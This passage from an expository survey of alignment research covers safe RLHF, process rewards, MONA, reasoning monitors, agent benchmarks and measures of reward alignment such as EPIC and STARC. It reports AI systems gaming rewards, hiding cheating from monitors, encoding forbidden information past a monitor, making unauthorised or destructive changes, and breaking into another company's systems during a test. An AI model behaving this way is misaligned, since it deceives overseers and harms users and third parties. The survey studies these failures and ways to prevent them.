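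Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this idea to language models. Raters judge separately how helpful and how harmful each answer is. The helpfulness judgments train a reward model, and the harm judgments train a cost model. Training then makes the language model as helpful as possible while keeping the expected harm below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that this gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and requires the model to meet it with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

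Stronger guarantees apply only to the costs the designer included. A limit on harmful answers does nothing about borrowed accounts if the cost model's training data contained no examples of them. Krakovna and colleagues similarly say that constraints work well if one knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general criterion.

### Rewards for the steps

With a process reward, a person or another model judges each step as it comes, so designers don't need a complete list of bad actions. Most of the early evidence is from mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on individual steps, using school-level problems. Both produced about the same share of wrong answers, and training on final answers needed less labelling. But reliably correct reasoning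 required feedback on the steps, or a learned model that imitated it. The best methods reduced wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, they reduced the share that reached it by the wrong means, through faulty reasoning, from 14.0% to 3.4%.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that feedback on outcomes is usually appropriate when success can be measured reliably and completely, and feedback on the process when it cannot. They also mention education, where the reasoning may matter for its own sake. Their rule is close to Merchant's, but they say less about whether anyone knows the right steps.

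In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger difference on harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps and used them to train a model that picks the best of many candidate solutions. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers. They used neither model to train the system that wrote the solutions, so the result is about recognising good reasoning, not about how an agent behaves when rewarded for it.

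Later attempts to use process rewards for training were less successful. DeepSeek tried them while developing R1 and gave them up. It reported in 2025 that it is hard to divide general reasoning into clear steps and to judge whether each step is correct, and that a model trained to judge the steps can also be exploited.

Designers can reduce this last problem by tying the process reward to the answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem whose answer is 117. An answer of 117 scores 1, and 118, a known near miss, scores 0.6. Any other answer gets a score for its reasoning steps, which gives a weak model something to learn from before it can solve the problem. The model loses 0.3 if it reasons in circles without reaching the right answer, and 0.5 if it does not present its answer in the required format. A near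 miss with circular reasoning therefore scores 0.3.

But the correct answer scores 1 even if the reasoning was circular, so the reasoning affects this reward only when the answer is wrong. This suits a designer who thinks good reasoning will help the model find the answer. A principal who objects to the colleague's account needs a judgment of the means that still counts when the parcel arrives on time.

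### Approval without reward for later effects

Judging each step may not be enough if the agent still maximises its total reward, because an early step can make later steps easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. They define it as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are needed to get the high return and neither is enough alone. Their solution, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, changes what counts towards the reward for each step. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest value of:

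r(s, a) + expected later rewards

A MONA agent leaves out the later rewards and picks the action with the highest value of:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look promising to the overseer.

Suppose the parcel agent can begin by comparing couriers' prices or by logging in to the colleague's account. An ordinary agent learns to log in, because that leads to a Friday delivery sooner. If the overseer gives 1 point for comparing prices and 0 for logging in, a MONA agent learns to compare prices. The later delivery does not affect this choice, so logging in gets no credit for leading to it.

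Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model marked the tests for correctness, and the program earned points for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests so easy that bad programs could pass them. With MONA, the model scored lower but wrote programs that did better on separate tests it had not written. The researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting less realistic.

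In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's decisions got much worse. It was conveying the nationality through the tone of the summary. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

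The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, but the task ended when the camera detected the first box going in. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera and collect two points, but the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the trained model learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA does not address bad behaviour that takes only one step. If the overseer does not recognise the colleague's account and approves of logging in, the agent will log in. The agent also has an incentive to make its steps look better to the overseer than they are.

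MONA makes the opposite trade-off to potential shaping, which the previous section described. Both give the agent a hint about how promising each step is, but in potential shaping the eventual reward corrects a bad hint, while in MONA nothing corrects the overseer. MONA therefore protects people from successful strategies they would not approve of, but it also prevents the agent from learning good strategies they do not understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later admired. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues think this drawback outweighs the benefit for current systems, and recommend better monitoring instead.

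### Reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives overseers another way to judge the means. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model could often detect cheating on programming tasks by reading the first model's reasoning. But when they trained the first model heavily with a reward that penalised it for reasoning the second model flagged, it continued to cheat and stopped saying so in its reasoning.

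The penalty was meant to make the agent give up bad means, but the agent could also avoid it by using them without writing about them. It would then keep whatever it gained by cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended against putting strong pressure on a model's written reasoning, even if this means accepting a less well-behaved model for now. OpenAI had given a similar reason in 2024 for not training the reasoning of its o1 model to comply with company policies. Under this approach, developers read the reasoning to find problems but do not reward or punish what it contains.

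The loan experiment appears to support this, since the model hid its use of nationality from a monitor. However, when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality, it still did not mention it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. Their experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but not that the monitor's penalty caused them.

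This objection applies less to rewards for actions than to rewards for reasoning. If the parcel agent loses points whenever the account records show an unauthorised booking, it can't avoid the penalty by describing its plan differently, though it could still look for an account without reliable records. Mathematics is a harder case, because the written steps are both the work the designer wants to reward and the evidence of how the model reached its answer.

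### Evidence from 2026

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents complete an ordinary office task but also do something they were not permitted to do. Eleven language models worked through 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a goal and a list of permitted changes, and a program checked every change the model made against the list. For instance, a model told to reply to a customer about an outage was not allowed to comment on the internal ticket as well.

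The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of these successful runs included unauthorised changes. The 12.8% figure includes runs on 45 tasks with ambiguous instructions, where the model should have asked a question before changing anything. Every run on these tasks counted as a success because there was no goal that a model could fail to reach. On the remaining tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change. A measure of results alone would rate GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 about equally, since both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of its runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

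The means were at fault in these runs. A model that guesses which of two emails the user meant may guess correctly and give her what she wanted, but it has still acted without knowing what she had authorised. The test measures whether the model had permission, not how much harm it did, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket counts as much as a message to the wrong client.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse figures for programming agents. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing a particular kind of harm. In one example, the user asks the agent to add the contents of one file to another with a script that is safe to run repeatedly. The agent combines the files but empties the first one so that the script can't add its contents twice.

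These figures do not show how often agents cause harm in normal use. Chen and colleagues adjusted each task up to five times until an agent completed it harmfully, and then selected 150 of the 1,046 tasks they found. However, stronger models, which had no part in the selection, often caused the same harms. Their program checks only the final state of the files, so in this case the description of the result was incomplete. If the original test had also checked that the first file was intact, a reward for results would have been enough.

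Both kinds of mistake can affect estimates of a model's abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust. A model that cheats may pass the check without doing the task, so that the result is misjudged, or it may do the task by means the rules forbid. Counting both as failures is reasonable in a test of ability, but a developer would need to fix them differently.

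In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Both the result they pursued and the means they used were wrong. Working out how to satisfy a scorer is different from doing what the scorer is supposed to measure, and breaking into another company would have been unacceptable even in pursuit of the right result.

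In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) mentions the attack as an example of AI agents imposing costs on other firms. In his economic model, an owner cannot enforce how an agent uses its computing capacity. The agent values both the firm's profit and a proxy score, which it can raise by, for example, passing a test without solving the intended problem. It diverts capacity to the proxy until another unit would add no more to the score than to the profit the firm expects to keep.

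In another version of the model, owners can pay for verification, which reduces the agent's incentive to divert capacity. If all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. Pinter finds that extra verification does not always make people better off, but that moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification can. Because the model simplifies the economy, these results do not show how much real firms should verify.

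In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a failure of means, because a model can complete a task perfectly while exceeding what it was allowed to do.

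## How the overlap of two rankings is measured

Saying that an agent's goals nearly match its principal's requires a measure of how far two rankings agree. Askell and colleagues defined alignment as overlap but did not specify how to measure it. Statistics, game theory and reinforcement learning all offer measures, but these use different information about the two parties and can order the same agents differently.

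### Counting pairs

The simplest approach is to count the pairs of outcomes that both parties rank the same way. The statistician Maurice Kendall published a measure of this kind in 1938, now known as Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked alike − pairs ranked oppositely) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the parcel example, Agents 1 and 2 each agree with the principal on five of the six pairs, so both score (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The hurried designer's proxy reward gives 10 for any delivery by Friday and 0 otherwise. It orders three pairs as she does, reverses b and c, and ties the other two pairs, so it scores (3 − 1)/6 = 0.33, although some versions of tau adjust for ties.

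Tau is calculated from the order of the outcomes alone, so it works even when nobody can say how much better one outcome is than another. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how much the principal loses from a disagreement. She loses 4 points with Agent 2 whenever an affordable Friday delivery is available. With Agent 1 she loses 2 points, and only when no such delivery is available and the agent has to choose between b and c. Tau also doesn't measure attitudes to risk. The cautious agent from the first section, with utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0, has a perfect score of 1 but turns down gambles that the principal would take.

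### Comparing utilities

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) proposed a measure that accounts for the distances between outcomes. They study situations in which several principals each delegate to an agent and the agents affect one another. Their measure of individual alignment compares one agent with its own principal.

The measure first removes the arbitrary zero point and unit of each utility function. It centres the function by subtracting a constant, then divides the result by its length, or norm. Finally it takes the distance between the two normalised functions:

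IA = 1 − ½·m(û_ν − u_ν)

Here û is the principal's utility function, u is the agent's, the subscript ν marks the normalised versions, and m is the norm. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the mean and use the ordinary Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. All three utility functions in the parcel example have a mean of 5, so centring them gives:

| | a | b | c | d | Norm |
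|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 5 | 1 | −1 | −5 | √52 = 7.21 |
| Agent 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 | −5 | √52 = 7.21 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 5 | −1 | −5 | √52 = 7.21 |

Agent 1 differs from the principal by 2 on both b and c, so the distance is √(2² + 2²)/7.21 = 0.39 and the score is 1 − 0.39/2 = 0.80. Agent 2 differs by 4 on both a and b, so the distance is √(4² + 4²)/7.21 = 0.78 and the score is 0.61. Agent 2's disagreement therefore counts as more serious under this measure, which it could not under tau.

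A score of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means opposite ones. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes scores 0.5, because its normalised utilities are all 0. The cautious agent orders the outcomes exactly as the principal does, but it scores 0.76, less than Agent 1, because it values Monday almost as much as Friday and an expensive Friday almost as little as a lost parcel. This lower score makes sense if the agent often has to choose between gambles. If it always knows what each service will deliver, the cautious agent is the better of the two, since it never makes a choice the principal would reject.

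Sourbut and colleagues set out what they require of measures of alignment and capability:

- Any level of alignment can occur with any level of capability, both for single agents and for groups.
- An agent is perfectly aligned with its principal only if their preferences are identical, and perfectly misaligned only if they are opposite. A group is perfectly aligned only if all its members have identical preferences.
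- Maximally capable agents achieve the greatest possible welfare for themselves, and also for their principals if each agent is perfectly aligned with its own.
- If everyone in a group has the same preferences, the best they can achieve together is as good for each of them as getting their own way.
- Rewriting the utilities without changing the preferences does not change the scores.

The second requirement limits the choice of norm. Suppose one party ranks a first, b last, and c and d equally in between, while another ranks c first, d last, and a and b equally in between. Both prefer a to d. But if the norm were the sum of absolute values, their rankings would be as far apart as opposite rankings and score 0. Sourbut and colleagues rule this out by requiring a strictly convex norm, such as the Euclidean norm.

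The score also depends on which outcomes one lists. Suppose the parcel could also catch fire and burn down the depot, which everyone values at −100. Agent 2's score rises from 0.61 to 0.97 because agreement about the fire now makes up most of the normalised utilities, although the agent still prefers Monday and will act as before. Tau changes less, from 0.67 to 0.80, because the fire adds four pairs on which everyone agrees. A high score may therefore reflect agreement about disasters that nobody was going to cause. The measure can give outcomes different weights, but someone has to choose the weights. Sourbut and colleagues considered counting only the outcomes that self-interested agents would bring about, but rejected this because it would make alignment depend on capability.

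### What a score guarantees

The alignment score would be of little use if it said nothing about how the principal fares. Sourbut and colleagues prove a bound on her regret, which is how much worse she does than under the best available choice. For one principal and one agent, it is:

regret ≤ r·[u(best for her) − u(chosen)] + 4K·m̂·(1 − IA)

The first term is the agent's own loss from not choosing the outcome that is best for her. It is positive only if the agent has failed to get something it wanted, so a positive value reflects incompetence. The second term comes from the mismatch in preferences. Here m̂ is the norm of her centred utilities, r is that norm divided by the agent's, and K depends on which norm is used and equals 1 for the Euclidean norm.

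Agent 2 prefers its own choice, Monday, to her favourite by 4 points, so the bound on her regret is −4 + 4 × 7.21 × 0.39 = 7.3. Her actual regret is 4. For Agent 1 the bound is 5.7, but her actual regret is 0 because she and the agent both like outcome a best. These guarantees are weak, since the most she can lose is 10 points. With a score of 0.99 and a fully competent agent, she could lose at most 0.29 points.

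Matching each agent to its principal is not enough when several agents interact. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car gets a utility of 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is better whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the beach road, the average would have been 4. Even if each car's utilities were identical to its passenger's, the passengers would still end up in a traffic jam.

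The paper therefore also defines collective alignment, which measures how far each player's preferences are from a combined ranking that represents the group's welfare. With the same mean and norm as before, the two cars score 0.35. This score implies that the best joint result can fall at most 2.8 short of the 6 that each car would get if it had the motorway to itself. The best joint result is an average of 4, so the actual shortfall is 2.

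Scale also becomes a problem again when there are several principals. Suppose one customer's agent has utilities ten times as large as the customer's own, while a second customer's agent has utilities identical to that customer's. Both agents score 1, but if they cooperate to maximise their total utility, they will favour the first customer. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and capable agents reach a result that can't be improved for one principal without harming another. This result is the best for the principals overall only if the agents' utilities are in the same proportions as the principals'. Normalising removes the scale of the utilities, so an agent's individual score can't reveal the problem.

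Sourbut and colleagues tested their measures in small random games with about ten outcomes, varying one measure at a time and keeping the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The bounds were looser in larger games. Alignment was also much easier than capability to estimate from a sample of outcomes. However, their samples included the agents' true utilities for those outcomes, which are the hardest part to find out for a real AI system, if it has utilities at all.

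### Measuring effects instead of preferences

Another approach is to measure what the agent does for the other party, regardless of what it prefers. In 2021 the researcher Alex Turner asked how to quantify the alignment of two players in a simple game with a table of payoffs. The two natural extremes were common-payoff games, in which the players always receive the same amount, and constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The difficulty was how to score the games in between. On his page for the problem, *question about defining alignment in simple setting*, Turner writes that he considers Vanessa Kosoy's answer a solution.

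Kosoy's measure places the agent's choice on a scale between the worst and the best it could have done for the other player, given what the other player does:

alignment = (what the other player gets − the worst possible) / (the best possible − the worst possible)

If all four parcel outcomes are available, Agent 1 chooses a and scores (10 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 1, while Agent 2 chooses b and scores 0.6. If no affordable service can deliver by Friday, the best available outcome for the principal is b, worth 6. Agent 1 then chooses c and scores 4/6 = 0.67, while Agent 2 still chooses b and scores 1. The table also includes the cautious agent and the clumsy agent from the second section. The clumsy agent shares the principal's utilities but loses half its parcels.

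| Agent | Kendall's tau | Individual alignment | Kosoy's measure, all outcomes available | Kosoy's measure, a unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Agent 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cautious agent | 1 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| Clumsy agent | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither agent's preferences changed when the Friday service became unavailable, but their ranking under Kosoy's measure reversed. The measure describes behaviour in one situation, so a high score may not carry over to another. It also reflects competence as well as motive, since the clumsy agent scores lower than Agent 2.

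Kosoy's measure has the advantage that it does not require the agent to have preferences. One needs to know only what the agent did, what else it could have done, and how much each possibility was worth to the other player. The measure can therefore score a system whose goals are unknown. The agent's preferences matter only if one uses them to predict its behaviour, for example by assuming that it chooses the response that is best for itself.

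One can also assume that both players are in equilibrium, meaning neither would gain by changing strategy alone, but then the measure is sometimes undefined. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Neither can then affect the other's average payoff, so the best and worst possible results are equal and the formula divides by zero. To avoid this, Kosoy suggests letting the agent choose after seeing the other player's strategy.

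The measure also has a separate score for each direction. If one player cooperates and the other exploits her, the cooperator may be fully aligned with the exploiter while the exploiter is not aligned with her at all. Individual alignment, like overlap in general, is the same in both directions, so it is less suitable for judging whether an agent serves its principal.

### Conflict in a population

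*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures the misalignment of a whole population, which may include people, firms and AI systems. It adapts a model of public controversy that counts how many people disagree about a topic, and defines misalignment as the chance that two agents picked at random have conflicting goals.

Suppose ten people share a parcel agent. Six want it to choose the fastest service and four want the cheapest, and these goals are incompatible. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick two people in order, and in 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 of them the two people's goals conflict, so the misalignment is 48/90 ≈ 0.53. If nine of the ten agreed, it would be 0.2. With k incompatible goals, misalignment is highest when people are evenly divided among them. In a large population, this maximum approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for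 four.

Goals can also conflict partially. Kierans and colleagues give each pair of goals a probability of conflict between 0 and 1. They multiply it by the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of two weights, which represent how much each agent cares. They score each "problem area" separately, so two agents can be aligned in one area and misaligned in another, and then average the results.

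In one example, Kierans and colleagues consider a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. For groceries, they set the conflict between every pair at 0.1, because the customer wants convenience and the system suggests useful items. For household goods, they set the conflict between the customer and the system at 0.9, because the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases while the system tries to sell as much as possible. The resulting misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. Because the researchers chose the conflict values and weights themselves, these figures illustrate how the model combines its inputs and don't measure misalignment in a real shop.

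Averaging across problem areas can hide the most important conflict. In the other example from Kierans and colleagues, self-driving cars and pedestrians may disagree about how to avoid eight kinds of incident. The pedestrians give a weight of 0.99 to not being hit and at most 0.15 to anything else. If the two groups are equal in number and conflict completely, the published weights give a misalignment of about 0.35 for collisions with pedestrians but only 0.11 overall. The researchers note that the low weights keep the total low.

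Using the geometric mean creates a further problem for judging AI systems. If either agent's weight is 0, the product is 0, and the pair counts as fully aligned in that area. A robot that does not care about vases would therefore count as fully aligned on vases with an owner who treasures them, even though it would knock them over. The model is better suited to conflicts between parties who want incompatible things than to harm from an indifferent agent.

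### Why plain distance fails for reward functions

Comparing two reward functions in reinforcement learning is harder than comparing two lists of outcomes, because the rewards depend on individual steps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why it doesn't work to treat each function as a long list of numbers and take the Euclidean distance between the lists.

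The plain distance between two reward functions mostly reflects the size of their numbers, which has no effect on what the agent should do. If R is the principal's rewards of 10, 6, 4 and 0, then 100R ranks policies in the same order as R, but the two are about 1,221 apart. The functions 0.001R and −0.001R are only about 0.025 apart, but they rank policies in opposite orders, and an agent trained on −0.001R would try to lose the parcel.

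Researchers have more often evaluated a reward function by training an agent on it and observing how the agent behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. A good reward function may seem bad because the training failed, and a bad one may seem good because the agent never met a situation in which the error mattered. They give the example of a user who prefers A to B to C, while the learned reward prefers A to C to B. The agent goes to A, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. Agent 1 has the same kind of flaw, and nobody would notice it in a week when affordable Friday deliveries were available.

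One could also check the learned rewards on a set of test cases, but an agent optimising the reward function will look for situations where the reward is high, and these may be unlike the test cases. A better measure would compare the reward functions directly and ignore differences that do not change how they rank policies.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed such a measure, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It ignores differences that come from multiplying by a positive number or from potential shaping, which adds rewards for progress without changing the best policy.

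The first step rewrites each reward function in a standard, or canonical, form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the user chooses, and E is the average over those draws. The formula takes the reward for a move, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one, and subtracts a constant.

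To see why this removes potential shaping, take the three parcel states from the earlier example, with potentials of 4 for the office, 8 for the depot and 0 for delivered. The average potential is 4 and γ is 0.9. For a move from the office to the depot, shaping changes the four parts of the formula as follows:

- The reward for the move itself rises by 3.2, as before.
- The average reward for leaving the depot changes by 0.9 × 4 − 8 = −4.4, which after discounting contributes −3.96.
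- The average reward for leaving the office changes by 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4, and subtracting this contributes 0.4.
- The average reward over all moves also changes by −0.4, and subtracting its discounted value contributes 0.36.

These add up to 3.2 − 3.96 + 0.4 + 0.36 = 0, so the canonical reward is the same with and without the potential. The terms cancel in the same way for any potential and any move.

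The remaining steps are to normalise the canonical rewards and measure the distance between them. EPIC does both with the Pearson correlation ρ, which is unaffected by the scale of either function:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 between reward functions that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 between a function and its negative. When computed with the mean and the Euclidean norm, the individual alignment score equals 1 minus this distance. If rewards depend only on which of the four parcel outcomes the agent reaches, and all four have equal weight, canonicalising a function only subtracts its mean. The distance from the principal's rewards is then 0.20 for Agent 1's utilities and 0.39 for Agent 2's.

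EPIC is a pseudometric, which works like an ordinary distance except that two different functions can be 0 apart. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), which builds on EPIC, describes this property as ideal for recognising reward functions that look different but are equivalent. EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two functions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this when consulting the true reward takes a lot of resources. Researchers can build one approximation within a known distance of the true reward, then compare many learned rewards with the approximation. Each learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the approximation plus the approximation's distance from the true reward.

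Their main theorem limits the regret from following the wrong reward function. If A is the true reward, B is the other one, and each agent follows the best policy for its own reward, then:

regret under A ≤ 16K·‖A‖·D(A, B)/(1 − γ)

Here ‖A‖ is the size of the true rewards, and K depends on the coverage distribution, the weights that EPIC gives to different moves. K is small if those weights are close to how often the two policies make each move, and very large if the policies often make moves to which EPIC gives little weight. The theorem holds even in an environment that the agent has never seen, as long as the coverage is adequate. The regret approaches 0 as D approaches 0.

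No distance of this kind could also give a lower bound on regret in every environment. Gleave and colleagues imagine a world in which the agent's actions have no effect and the next state is always random. All policies then do equally well, so following the wrong reward causes no regret, however different it is from the right one.

### When EPIC misses an important difference

Because EPIC does not depend on the environment, it counts moves that can't happen. Gleave and colleagues wanted this, since a move that is impossible in training may become possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), by Blake Wulfe and colleagues, argues, however, that a learned reward function may give meaningless values for moves unlike anything in its training data. It proposes a modified measure, DARD, which takes into account the moves that are possible from each state.

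In the earlier example with three parcel states, delivery from the depot earned 10, and the designer considered a plain bonus of 3 for sending the parcel to the depot. If every other move earns 0 and all nine combinations of starting and ending state get equal weight, the EPIC distance between the reward functions with and without the bonus is only 0.14, less than the 0.20 between the principal and Agent 1. Yet adding the bonus changes the best policy from one that delivers the parcel to one that never does.

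This does not contradict the theorem, because the bound is too loose here to guarantee anything. If each state has two actions and EPIC weights every move equally, the bound is more than 1,000 points, while the principal can lose at most 9.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC (standardised reward comparison), a family of measures that take the environment into account. Like EPIC, STARC measures canonicalise and normalise the reward functions, then measure the distance between them, but their canonicalisation also removes a third kind of difference, the redistribution of reward among the possible results of an action. By the theorem in the first section, no other kind of change preserves the order of all policies, so a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions put all policies in the same order.

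There are several ways to canonicalise a reward function. Skalse and Abate take the equivalent function with the smallest norm. Skalse and colleagues also offer an easier method, which starts from any fixed reference policy:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ·V(S′)]

V(s) is the expected return under R from starting in state s and following the reference policy, and S′ is the state that the action leads to in this environment. The formula replaces each reward with the amount the agent gains or loses by taking that action instead of following the reference policy.

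In the parcel example, suppose the reference policy is to send the parcel straight through. Delivery from the depot has a reward of 10, so the depot is worth 10 and the office is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Calling the parcel back to the office has a reward of 0, so its canonical reward is 0 − 10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. With the plain bonus, the office is worth 3 + 9 = 12, so calling the parcel back has a canonical reward of 0 − 10 + 0.9 × 12 = 0.8. All other possible moves have a canonical reward of 0 because the reference policy would make them.

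The second step divides each canonical function by its norm. The only reward left in either function is the one for calling the parcel back, which is negative in the original function and positive in the one with the bonus, so normalising makes the two functions exact opposites. The third step takes the distance between the normalised functions and halves it so that the result runs from 0 to 1.

| Reward function | Canonical reward for calling the parcel back | STARC distance from the original | EPIC distance from the original |
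|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| With the potential | −1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| With the plain bonus | 0.8 | 1 | 0.14 |

STARC gives the bonus the largest possible distance because the two functions rank the available policies in opposite orders. The agent can only deliver the parcel or call it back, and each function ranks a different option higher.

Skalse and colleagues explain this geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it makes each move, counting later moves less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that move. A reward function acts as a direction, and the best policy lies furthest in that direction. STARC essentially measures the angle between two such directions, after removing the parts along which policies cannot differ. In the simpler case of four outcomes, the angle between Agent 1's utilities and the principal's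 is 23 degrees, and for Agent 2 it is 46 degrees. The plain bonus changes the full direction only slightly, but it reverses the only part that affects the agent's choice.

### What the two regret bounds establish

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d has both an upper and a lower bound on regret. The upper bound says that if R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ costs, by the standard of R₁, no more than:

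J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁, R₂)

J₁ is a policy's value under R₁, and U is a constant independent of the two reward functions. The term in brackets is the difference in value between the best and worst policies, so the bound limits the share of the possible value that can be lost. The bound covers any improvement according to R₂, not just a switch to the best policy, which matters because training rarely finds that policy.

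The lower bound says that, for any two reward functions, there is some pair of policies for which R₂ approves of the switch and the loss under R₁ is at least:

L·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁, R₂)

L is another positive constant. With only an upper bound, the distance could be large even if no switch lost much value, but the lower bound rules this out. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the worst possible regret to be small. In the example with the plain bonus, switching from sending the parcel straight through to sending it back and forth lowers the value under the original reward from 9 to 0, which is the whole possible range.

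EPIC lacks both guarantees in this form. Its theorem compares the loss with the size of the rewards instead of the difference between the best and worst policies. Suppose the reward function gives 1,000 for moving the parcel instantly from the office to the recipient, which can't happen. The best and worst policies are still only 9 points apart, so a loss of 9 is the most the principal can suffer, yet it is small compared with 1,000. Skalse and colleagues also show that DARD can report a difference between functions that order all policies identically, because impossible moves still affect its result. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

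Any two measures with both bounds also agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially settled how to measure the distance between reward functions. This is fair for the worst case in a known environment, but it leaves important choices open. Two STARC measures can differ by a constant factor in either direction, so they may disagree about which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one. The bounds guarantee that constants U and L exist, but not that they are close together. The lower bound guarantees only that there is a switch that lowers the true reward, not that training would lead an agent to make it.

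Their experiments show that these choices matter. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured how well 223 distances predicted regret across 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure using the same Euclidean norm. Replacing that norm with the sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Another combination of norms reduced EPIC's to 0.052. These results are some evidence that STARC is the better measure on average as well as in the worst case, although random environments may not resemble the ones in which people use AI systems.

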